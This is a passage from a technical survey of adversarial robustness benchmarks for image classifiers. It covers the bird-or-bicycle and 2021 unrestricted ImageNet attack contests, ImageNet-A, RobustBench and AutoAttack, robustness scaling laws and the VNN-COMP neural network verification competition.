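Brown and colleagues warned that passing these tests would prove little. To show why, they wrote a defence that stops both the Boundary Attack and SPSA without improving the underlying network. It adds random noise to the image and reports complete certainty in the label the network scores highest. The noise keeps moving the decision boundary, so the Boundary Attack cannot follow it. SPSA estimates a slope by comparing the model's confidence on two nearby images, and it finds no slope if both values are exactly 1.

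The project page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, gives these accuracies for birds and bicycles at 80% coverage, which means a model could leave out a fifth of the images.

| Model | Clean images | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network trained on ImageNet | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Undefended network trained on birds and bicycles | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
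| TRADESv2 (January 2019) | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN (December 2019) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Hongyang Zhang, one of the inventors of TRADES, submitted the third model with Xin Li. Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted the fourth, the only one to stop every attack. Methods developed for small perturbations therefore did well here, but two of the three attacks used these. In a side test on two classes of MNIST digits, however, a network trained with the PGD method of Mądry's group scored 0% against rotations and shifts.

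The main contest seems never to have opened. According to the project page, Qin and her colleagues had claimed to solve the warm-up, and the organisers were checking the submission and preparing the launch. A copy of the page on the software index Ecosyste.ms dates that notice to April 2020. The organisers last changed the project's files on 17 September 2020, according to a December 2025 listing, Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*. They named no winner and announced no prize sum, and the page still says they are checking the submission.

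### The 2021 competition on ImageNet

Researchers at Alibaba and their academic partners completed a competition that set no limit on how much an attack could change an image. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) reports that teams submitted only attacks and the organisers supplied the models. The organisers chose 15,000 ImageNet pictures that those models classified correctly and used 5,000 in each of three stages.

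In the first two stages, teams uploaded altered images and a program scored them. Write ASR for the attack success rate, the share of images that fooled the models. The score was

$$S = 100 \times \text{ASR} \times \sqrt{1 - \frac{\min(\text{FID},\,200)}{200}} \times \sqrt{1 - 2\,(\ell - 0.2)}$$

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the overall statistics of the altered images with those of the originals, as a rough measure of how natural they look. The symbol $\ell$ stands for LPIPS, a distance between each altered image and its original, computed from a neural network's internal features instead of raw pixels. The program treated values of $\ell$ below 0.2 as 0.2 and those above 0.7 as 0.7, so a slight change did not lower the score and a very large one reduced it to zero.

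An attack that fools the models 80% of the time with an FID of 20 and an LPIPS of 0.3 scores about 68. One that succeeds 95% of the time with an FID of 60 and an LPIPS of 0.5 scores about 50.

The organisers added LPIPS so that teams could not simply submit existing pictures known to fool classifiers. This made the contest more restrictive than the bird-or-bicycle contest. Attackers had no fixed limit on the size of the change, but they lost points for moving away from the original image.

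In the final, people took over the scoring. The finalists submitted their programs, and the organisers ran them on 5,000 secret images. When an altered image fooled the model, five people compared it with the original. If a majority thought the content had changed, the image scored zero. Otherwise, its score was the average of their marks for visual quality, divided by five, so a perfect attack would have scored 5,000.

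| Team | Success, stage 1 | Success, stage 2 | Program's score, stage 2 | Final score from judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 86.96% | 82.76% | 74.93 | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | 46.08% | 76.04% | 57.32 | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 92.78% | 76.6% | 63.31 | 1,861 |
| Advers | 95.14% | 80.0% | 66.27 | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | 78.26% | 80.0% | 56.37 | 1,805 |

The program and the judges both ranked the winner first, but they ordered the other entries differently. Advers had the second-best stage 2 score of these five but finished fourth. Its attack fooled the final model on 95.48% of the images, but its marks from the judges work out at about 1.9 out of 5. The winner averaged 2.85, which implies that its attack fooled the model on about 78% of the images.

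Chen and colleagues count 3,007 submissions from around one hundred teams. The winners' paper, *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022), reports 1,559 teams, which probably includes everyone who registered.

The winning attack was a close relative of those from 2017 and 2018. AdvRandom, whose members included Hongyang Zhang, combined momentum, blurred gradients and random resizing, and chose a separate L-infinity limit for each image:

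1. Attack one group of eight networks with a limit of 4 out of 255.
2. Show the result to a second group of eight networks.
3. Stop if those networks give the correct label a probability below 1%.
4. Otherwise, try again with the next limit: 6, 8, 12, 16, 32 and finally 64.

The second group stands in for the target model, which the attacker could not query. Images that are easy to attack therefore get only a faint perturbation.

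GoodAdv used a Fourier transform to split each image into waves, from broad shading to fine texture, and searched for a weight to multiply each wave by. The search changed the finest waves fastest, because people notice changes to them least, and applied the same weights to all three colours to avoid a visible tint.

The remaining three teams also used iterative transfer attacks. Advers allowed changes of up to 32 out of 255 and fangzheng00 up to 16, while DemiguiseWoo added LPIPS to its loss to keep the images close to the originals. So most of the leading entries set an epsilon even though the contest didn't require one. Advers had tried many kinds of attack in the first stage and settled on L-infinity perturbations because the program scored them higher. This choice reflects the scoring more than what a real attacker would do, since a spammer or a pirate isn't scored on how closely an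 image resembles the original.

### The cost of asking people

Researchers who publish unrestricted attacks often describe the results as natural-looking without testing this properly. For *SCOOTER* (2025), Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues showed real and altered ImageNet pictures to 346 people and collected more than 34,000 ratings. They tested three attacks that change an image's colours and three that use diffusion models, a type of image generator. For all six attacks, participants could tell that the pictures had been modified.

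Whether that counts as failure depends on the rules. Fazlija and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example as one that people rate about as unmodified as the original. The bird-or-bicycle rules would have allowed an obvious alteration as long as everyone still saw a bird. Those rules better fit most of the attackers in Gilmer and colleagues' taxonomy, who only need to preserve the content.

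A single study of this kind is affordable. Fazlija and colleagues recommend sessions of 18 minutes at about £9 an hour, or £2.70 per person, so 346 participants would cost roughly £930 before fees. Contests need far more human work, whereas a computer can check an L-infinity limit on the same images in seconds. Under the bird-or-bicycle rules, each team could submit ten images a day. Over the 90 days a defence had to survive, that allowed 900 images per team, which would need at least 2,700 human checks. The 2021 final called for up to 25,000 judgements of content and up to 25,000 of quality for each finalist.

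Human verdicts are also harder to reproduce. The SCOOTER procedure screens people for colour blindness and checks that they understand the task and pay attention. Earlier studies typically left out at least one such safeguard or did not report it, so another group could easily get different answers. Brown and colleagues planned to publish every judge's response and to discard any image on which the judges disagreed. Discarding those images makes the verdicts more dependable, but it also removes difficult cases that matter in practice, such as a bicycle half hidden behind a parked car.

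Human judgement of an image's content is worth the effort when testing a claim about security, because pixel distance does not measure whether the content has changed. Such judgement is impractical for comparing dozens of defences every month, which helps explain why leaderboards such as RobustBench kept a fixed epsilon.

### ImageNet-A

A fixed dataset needs human checking only once. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced one called ImageNet-A, which contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that a standard classifier got wrong and covers 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They chose classes for which a mistake would be serious, such as labelling a Persian cat as a candle, and left out pairs of nearly identical dog breeds.

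They built the dataset in five steps:

1. Download photographs of each class from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, using the labels that users had given them.
2. Run two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each photograph, and delete it if either is right on any crop.
3. Delete it too if either gives the correct class more than 15% confidence.
4. Keep at most 15 examples of each particular confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx.
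5. Select clear pictures of a single class by hand.

For dragonflies, the process began with 81,413 photographs. The classifiers' filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the final selection by hand left 80.

Ordinary classifiers get at least 90% of normal ImageNet pictures in these 200 classes right. On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%, and DenseNet-121, a different design that was not used in the filtering, scored around 2%. The photographs therefore expose weaknesses that many networks share, such as relying on background and texture. One classifier labelled successive frames of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the graduate students who built the dataset would get about 90% of ImageNet-A right.

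Better architectures helped most at the time. A large Res2Net reached 22.4%, and DeiT-base, an early vision transformer, reached 28.2%. Pre-training a ResNet-50 on about ten times as much data raised its score to 11.41%. Adversarial training did not help, and the network trained that way scored 1.68%.

Scores have since risen a great deal. Meta's *Perception Encoder* (2025) averages 86.6% on a group of ImageNet robustness datasets without training specific to them. Its score on ImageNet-A alone may differ, but models of this kind clearly recognise many objects in unusual settings that the networks of 2019 failed to recognise.

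This is real progress on difficult photographs, but it does not show that a model can resist an attacker who adapts. The filter selected photographs that two ResNet-50s got wrong. An attacker facing a new model would run the filter again with that model in place of the old ones. If the new model labelled 99.9% of the 81,413 dragonfly photographs correctly, it would still get about 81 wrong. That is roughly as many dragonfly photographs as ImageNet-A contains, though some of the 81 would be unclear or mislabelled. Gilmer and colleagues point out that, in general, if the attacker has to move first, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them. In 2019 even that was difficult here. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A, and it still scored below 2% on the rest.

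An experiment with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with their captions, separates the two abilities. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, found that one version classified 29.71% of ImageNet-A correctly, nearly fourteen times the ResNet-50's score. After they ran ten steps of PGD on the same photographs with an epsilon of just 1/255, accuracy fell to 0.09%, or about seven pictures out of 7,500.

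After Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on adversarial examples, its accuracy under PGD rose to 4.04%, but its accuracy on the unaltered ImageNet-A photographs fell to 13.32%. A ranking by accuracy on the unaltered photographs would therefore put the fine-tuned model below the original, even though it was more robust to PGD.

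## RobustBench and AutoAttack

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their robust accuracy at a fixed epsilon. Its founders, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), counted more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples. *RobustBench* explains that it was often unclear which published defences worked and which had only faced weak attacks.

Seven of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined in 2018 relied on masked gradients. Defenders responded by testing their work with adaptive attacks, but these attacks were often weak. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry re-examined 13 newer defences whose inventors had tried adaptive attacks, and found stronger attacks that circumvented all 13.

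One of the 13 was k-winners-take-all, by Xiao and colleagues, which keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the output can change abruptly and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to nearby points. The inventors reported a robust accuracy of 52.4% on CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues later reduced it to 7.40% with a random search that uses no gradients.

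Designing a new attack for every defence is too much work for a leaderboard with dozens of entries. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, a standard test that anyone can run without adjusting it. Croce and Hein recommended it as the minimum test for any new defence, not as a replacement for adaptive attacks.

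### Four attacks with nothing to tune

AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Each attack runs only on the images that survived the previous ones, which saves time without changing the result.

The first two attacks are versions of PGD. In ordinary PGD, someone has to choose the step size. Large steps overshoot, and small ones may not get far enough before the attack ends. The choice can greatly affect the result, as it did in the tests of logit pairing. A defender who picks a poor step size, deliberately or not, gets a better score.

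Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts the step size according to its own progress:

1. Start with a step of twice epsilon, which is 16/255 when epsilon is 8/255.
2. Make each move a mixture of 75% new gradient step and 25% previous move, and keep the image within the limit.
3. Stop to check progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 of 100.
4. At each check, halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. Halve it too if the best loss has not improved since then and the last check left the step size alone.
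5. After halving, return to the best image found so far.

APGD therefore searches widely at first and then refines its best result. Croce and Hein compared it with six versions of PGD on 43 networks, using the usual cross-entropy loss. APGD beat all six on 32 of the networks, but the average difference was small. It lowered accuracy to 54.00% on average, compared with 54.84% for the strongest single version of PGD.

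Changing the loss made a larger difference on some networks. Write $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$, $p_i$ for its probability and $y$ for the correct class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

If $p_y$ is close to 1 for the correct label, every other $p_i$ is close to 0. All the terms are then nearly zero, and the computer may round them to exactly zero. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a large number can cause this without changing any of its predictions.

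Croce and Hein replaced the cross-entropy loss in the second attack with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 7 and 4, the loss is $-(10-7)/(10-4) = -0.5$. The loss is still −0.5 if the network multiplies every logit by 1,000, so this scaling no longer hides the gradient. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss and makes a separate attempt for each of the nine most likely wrong classes, much as MultiTargeted does.

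The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, instead of the highest loss within epsilon. At each step, it treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves towards it. The fourth, the Square Attack, is a black-box attack that uses the model's scores. It changes random square regions of the image and keeps a change if it helps, for up to 5,000 queries. Gradient masking does not stop it because it doesn't use gradients.

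### What the test found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 networks from recent papers. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the one exception, the published figure was 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's and had required 180 restarts of PGD.

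The table gives results for five of the CIFAR-10 networks, each labeled with the names of the researchers who developed it. Epsilon is 8/255, except for Atzmon and Xiao, where it is the nearly identical 0.031.

| Developers | Clean | Published robust accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 89.69% | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
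| Mądry | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon | 81.30% | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

With cross-entropy APGD alone, Pang's network would have scored 89.48%, well above today's leaderboard record, but the second attack succeeded on every image. Atzmon's network has the large logits described above, and ordinary PGD began to work on it when Croce and Hein divided them by a constant. On Xiao's network, FAB found no adversarial examples and the Square Attack did best. The DLR attack was the most reliable of the four, never more than 12 points behind the best single attack on any network.

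The last two attacks, FAB and the Square Attack, are included mainly to catch masked gradients. They add very little on networks with ordinary adversarial training, such as the first two in the table. For example, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) reports that they fooled its networks on no images beyond those where the two APGD attacks had already succeeded.

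The public MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges provide an independent check on AutoAttack. It cut the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 44.04%, one image short of the best specialised attack's 44.03%. It cut the MNIST network's accuracy to 88.50%. The Square Attack alone cut it to 88.56%, about two points lower than either version of APGD did. This gap fits the evidence that the thresholds in the MNIST network's first layer hide useful gradients.

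### The leaderboard's rules

An automatic test is reliable only for certain kinds of model, so RobustBench restricts what people can enter:

- The model's gradients with respect to the image must in general not be zero. This excludes defences that round pixel values.
- The model must always give the same answer to the same image, which excludes random resizing and added noise.
- The model must not run an optimisation loop while classifying, for example to clean up the image step by step, because computing gradients through such a loop is difficult or very expensive.

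Croce and colleagues say that defences that break these rules usually make attacks harder without removing the adversarial examples. They accept that the rules may exclude some good ideas, and say they will relax the rules if someone finds a reliable standard test for models that break them.

RobustBench's main rankings use an L-infinity epsilon of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Another ranking uses an L2 epsilon of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Attackers have white-box access, and an attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. Separate rankings measure accuracy on images with noise, blur and other common corruptions that aren't chosen to fool the model.

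Entrants must have a public paper and share their network's weights with the organisers, who run AutoAttack themselves. An entry without shared weights can appear temporarily, marked as unverified.

Anyone can also submit a stronger attack on a listed model. The leaderboard lists both accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known robust accuracy, the lowest figure from any valid attack. RobustBench describes the two kinds of test as complementary. A warning appears if the Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, a known sign of gradient masking. Xiao's network prompted this rule. AutoAttack had measured its robust accuracy at 18.50%, but running the Square Attack 30 times instead of once lowered that to 7.40%.

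This arrangement still depends on volunteers. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on outside evaluations, and Croce and colleagues say it received too few to stay up to date. With AutoAttack, every entry gets one serious test even if no outside evaluations arrive.

### Records on CIFAR-10

The table tracks the highest robust accuracy at 8/255, using the best known figure where it differs from AutoAttack's. In a WideResNet's name, the first number is its depth in layers and the second is its width. The size of the deepest network is estimated from shallower networks of the same width.

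| Date | Network | Parameters | Added training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, tested March 2020 | WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | Real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | Real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | Real | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
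| 2023 | Modified WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| April 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | About 365 million | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| June 2024 | The same, with MeanSparse | About 365 million | 300 million synthetic | 93.63% | 75.28% |

The last network still held the record in July 2026, when Bunzel analysed the leaderboard in *VanillaBench* (2026). The leaderboard had no models newer than 2024.

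A vision transformer with 302 million parameters came close. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reports 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy for it. Its clean accuracy is about two points higher than that of any network in the table.

### More data and longer training

All these networks use adversarial training, and most of the recent ones use a form of it called TRADES. The main gains since 2020 have come from training on more images.

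CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and adversarial training overfits them badly. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) attacked one of the 2023 record holders on both its training images and test images. Under attack, the network classified 93.44% of the training images correctly but only 73.87% of the test images. Without an attack, the gap was much smaller, at 99.15% and 93.27%. The network's robustness did not fully carry over to new images, even though it had trained with 50 million synthetic images.

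Wu and colleagues trained the same transformer on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and images from a diffusion model to measure the effect of synthetic images. Without synthetic images, its accuracy was 77.16% on clean images and 56.85% under 40 steps of PGD. When 90% of the training images were synthetic, these figures rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. Training on synthetic images alone gave almost the same result.

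The quality of the synthetic images matters as well as their number. A WideResNet-70-16 from 2021 reached 66.11% robust accuracy with 100 million synthetic images, while the 2023 version reached 70.69% with 50 million from a better generator, though some other training settings also changed. Longer training also helped Wu and colleagues, whose larger transformer rose from 72.17% to 74.97% when trained for 10,000 passes instead of 2,000.

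### Scaling laws for robustness

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this approach could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted formulas to the loss under attack. The main one was

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

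$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. $E'$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and dataset. Both $B'$ and $E'$ depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance.

According to the formulas, the earlier record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it, and a smaller network trained on more images would have done better. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters using the same amount of computation. It scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. With more computation, they trained the WideResNet-94-16 that set the 73.71% record.

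But the formulas predict that accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, nearly a billion times as many as the record network used. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time.

The prediction that scaling alone will require an impractical amount of computation is more reliable than the exact ceiling, which comes from extending a curve across nearly nine orders of magnitude of computation. The estimates also cover only WideResNets trained with one method. The transformer of Wu and colleagues already outperformed the 73.71% network with fewer parameters and a sixth as many distinct synthetic images, although it trained for a long time.

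### How people do on the same images

To find out why accuracy might level off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members labelled the attacked images and then the originals, and GPT-4 labelled the attacked images.

The people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average. If they would also have been right on all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be

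$$\frac{7{,}371 + 0.637 \times 2{,}629}{10{,}000} \approx 90.5\%$$

The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4. The human figure is close to the ceiling that the scaling laws predict, and Bartoldson and colleagues treat each result as support for the other.

They classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid, meaning that their original class was no longer clear. An image was valid if at least two of the four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the labellers made the same mistake. One attacked picture of a horse, for instance, no longer looked like a horse to them. By the usual definition, such a picture is not an adversarial example, since a person gets it wrong too.

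This contradicts an assumption behind the leaderboard. Croce and colleagues took their epsilons from earlier work, which had chosen them so that perturbations would not change the correct label. At 8/255, attacks on robust networks evidently do change it sometimes, because fooling such a network often requires adding features of another class to the image, which can also mislead a person.

However, invalid images do not explain why the network does worse than people. Leaving them out raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

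The human estimate is uncertain. It comes from three researchers who knew the subject, and it assumes that people make no errors on the images the network got right. The researchers misread more than a tenth of the 2,629 images before any attack, so some of these were hard to recognise at 32 by 32 pixels. But the attack targeted the network, and one designed to fool people within the same limit might lower their accuracy further.

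Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid images from the benchmark. It would be difficult to make one list of removals for all networks, because AutoAttack computes new perturbations for each network. An image that becomes unrecognisable in an attack on one network may remain clear in an attack on another.

### Records on ImageNet

On ImageNet the perturbation limit is 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 limit, but the classifier has to choose among 1,000 classes. In March 2020, Croce and Hein tested only one network at this limit, using 1,000 images, and found 63.4% clean accuracy and 27.6% robust accuracy.

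Vision transformers and newer convolutional networks then replaced the older ResNets. The transformers in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) took first place on the leaderboard. The same paper reports 47.42% for Swin-B, a rival transformer. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that small design changes also mattered. The most important was processing the image with a few convolutional layers first, instead of cutting it straight into patches.

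By mid-2024, a larger transformer, Swin-L, led with 59.56% robust and 78.92% clean accuracy. A combination of two networks was second, with 58.50% robust and 81.48% clean accuracy, according to *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024). Amini and colleagues then used MeanSparse to raise Swin-L's robust accuracy to 62.12%, with 78.86% clean accuracy. This was still the highest robust accuracy on the leaderboard in July 2026. Almost none of the ImageNet entries use additional training data. Outside the leaderboard, the developers of a much larger transformer trained on web-scale data reported in 2024 that it had beaten the previous record by 11.4 points.

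Small differences at the top of this ranking mean little. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack for a Swin-L with 196.5 million parameters, without MeanSparse. The model was adversarially trained at the same epsilon, and its clean accuracy was 79.7%. Differences in the trained weights or the test images could explain the higher score, but the gap between 59.56% and 62.3% is as large as the improvement that set the record.

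### The cost in clean accuracy

Robustness papers usually compare a new network with earlier robust ones, so readers may not notice how much clean accuracy it loses. Bunzel compared all 186 networks in the four main rankings with ordinary classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary classifier scores 99.5%, about six points more than the most robust network. On ImageNet, the best ordinary classifier scores 91.0%, about 12 points more.

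Part of this gap comes from the choice of architecture. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, robust networks lost an average of 7.59 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is less certain because Bunzel could find exact matches for fewer than half of the robust networks. The comparison may also understate the loss for networks trained on millions of synthetic images, because most of the ordinary networks of similar design were not trained on such images.

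### Defences that AutoAttack overrates

AutoAttack is public and never changes, so defenders can keep testing designs against it until one passes. Even without intending to cheat, a group that tries many designs and keeps the one with the highest score may select one that happens to disrupt AutoAttack's four attacks.

In "Ensemble everything everywhere" (2024), Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack for a defence that used no adversarial training. That score would have placed it among the best entries on the leaderboard. Their network processes several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions and combines predictions from its intermediate layers. Later that year, a group that included Carlini and Tramèr showed that the randomness and the way of combining predictions had masked the gradients. Standard adaptive techniques,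 such as averaging gradients over the random choices, removed most of the apparent robustness. RobustBench bans randomness to keep out such defences, but a paper can quote an AutoAttack score without meeting the leaderboard's rules.

The current record holder also deserves some caution. MeanSparse adds a step to a network that has already finished training. For each channel of features, it calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the training images, and then replaces every value close to the mean with the mean itself:

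$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}} - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the image, but an attacker can exploit them. Blocking them raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.57 points with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But the output is constant inside the blocked range, so its gradient there is zero, as in defences that round pixel values.

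Amini and colleagues acknowledge that MeanSparse masks gradients. They report that it also helps against black-box attacks, and that an adaptive attack lowers its score only slightly, to a level still well above the original network's. This is better evidence than most broken defences had, but it comes from the method's inventors. They also chose $\alpha$ by comparing robust accuracy at several settings, and for ImageNet they show this comparison only on test images, so some of MeanSparse's gain may come from fitting the test set. The networks' scores without MeanSparse, 73.71% and 74.97%, are probably a better guide to progress in adversarial training.

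### One distance and one epsilon

Most entrants train their networks at the epsilon that the leaderboard tests. A high score may not carry over to a larger epsilon or another distance, as happened with the MNIST challenge network.

Testing at a single epsilon also puts some defences at a disadvantage. Ding and colleagues adapted the size of the training perturbations to each image instead of training for one limit. Their network scored 41.44% at 8/255, below the 44.04% of Mądry's, but that comparison leaves out the larger and smaller perturbations they designed it for.

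Testing at several perturbation limits is easy to automate. *Auto-ART* (2026) automated this for ten CIFAR-10 networks from the leaderboard, under three distances, and reports worst-case failures that a test with one distance would miss. However, its largest L-infinity epsilon was 0.3, which makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, so failures at that size don't measure robustness.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically large and easy to detect. A system that screens its inputs might catch many of them, but an attacker who knew about the screening would try to evade it, and AutoAttack does not test such evasion. Croce and colleagues themselves call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use.

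## The neural network verification competition

A good AutoAttack score does not rule out a stronger attack. Verifiers are programs that try to prove that no attack can succeed within a given limit on changes to the input. They have competed every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The organisers supply networks and questions about them. For each robustness question, a tool must either prove that no input within the limit changes the network's prediction or produce one that does.

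### From a photograph to a formal property

Postovan and Erașcu (2023), in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, show how to write such a question for a traffic sign photograph of 30 by 30 pixels. The file has 2,700 input variables, one for each colour value, and 43 output variables, one for each class score. If one colour value in the photograph is 24 and epsilon is 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, the file states

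$$14 \le X_{2699} \le 34$$

and does the same for the other 2,699 values. It then states the opposite of what the user hopes to prove, which is that some other class scores at least as high as the correct one, number 38:

$$Y_0 \ge Y_{38} \;\text{ or }\; Y_1 \ge Y_{38} \;\text{ or }\; \dots \;\text{ or }\; Y_{42} \ge Y_{38}$$

Values that satisfy all these conditions are a counterexample, in this case an adversarial example. If a tool proves that no such values exist, the network is robust on this photograph at this epsilon. The variables are real numbers, so a counterexample may contain a value such as 24.7, which an ordinary image file cannot store.

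### Interval bounds and splitting into cases

Even if colour values are restricted to whole numbers, each could take 21 settings, which gives about $21^{2700}$ images. This is too many to test individually, so verifiers calculate bounds on what the network can output.

Take a toy network whose only input $x$ is the change to one pixel, scaled so that the attacker may choose anything from −1 to 1. Its hidden layer has two units:

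$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x) \qquad\qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = \max(0, -x)$$

The margin between the scores of the correct class and the competing class is $1.5 - a - b$, and the network is robust if this margin stays above zero. Interval bound propagation computes a lowest and a highest value at each step.

| Inputs considered | Range of $a$ | Range of $b$ | Lowest margin by the bounds |
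|---|---|---|---|
| All, −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 |
| Only 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |

The bound in the first row is negative, so it proves nothing. It is also too low, because interval bounds are computed without using the fact that both units depend on the same input. For $a$ and $b$ both to equal 1, $x$ would have to be 1 and −1 at once. After the split, one unit is always zero in each case, and the bound is exact. The two cases cover every allowed input, so together they prove that the network is robust.

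A ReLU unit needs splitting only if its input can be either positive or negative within the limit. Fifty such units could require $2^{50}$ cases, about a million billion. Verifiers reduce the work with branch and bound. They split on one unit, calculate new bounds for both halves, drop any half that is already proved, and split the rest again.

Better bounds also reduce the number of splits. α,β-CROWN, a tool from a team led by the University of Illinois, bounds each unit by a straight line in the input instead of a fixed number. In the toy network, $a \le (1+x)/2$ and $b \le (1-x)/2$. Adding these cancels $x$ and gives $a + b \le 1$, so the tool proves that the margin is at least 0.5 without any splitting. In deep networks the linear bounds are also loose, so α,β-CROWN combines them with branch and bound on a graphics processor.

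### Scoring

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give the current rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing if it runs out of time or gives no answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. There is no bonus for speed. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each instance, and these limits may total at most six hours.

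The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, the others get a proportional share, and a tool's final score is the sum of its benchmark scores. Participants vote on which benchmarks count towards the main ranking. VNN-COMP also asks benchmark proposers for a generator that produces instances from a random seed, which makes it harder to tune a tool to known instances.

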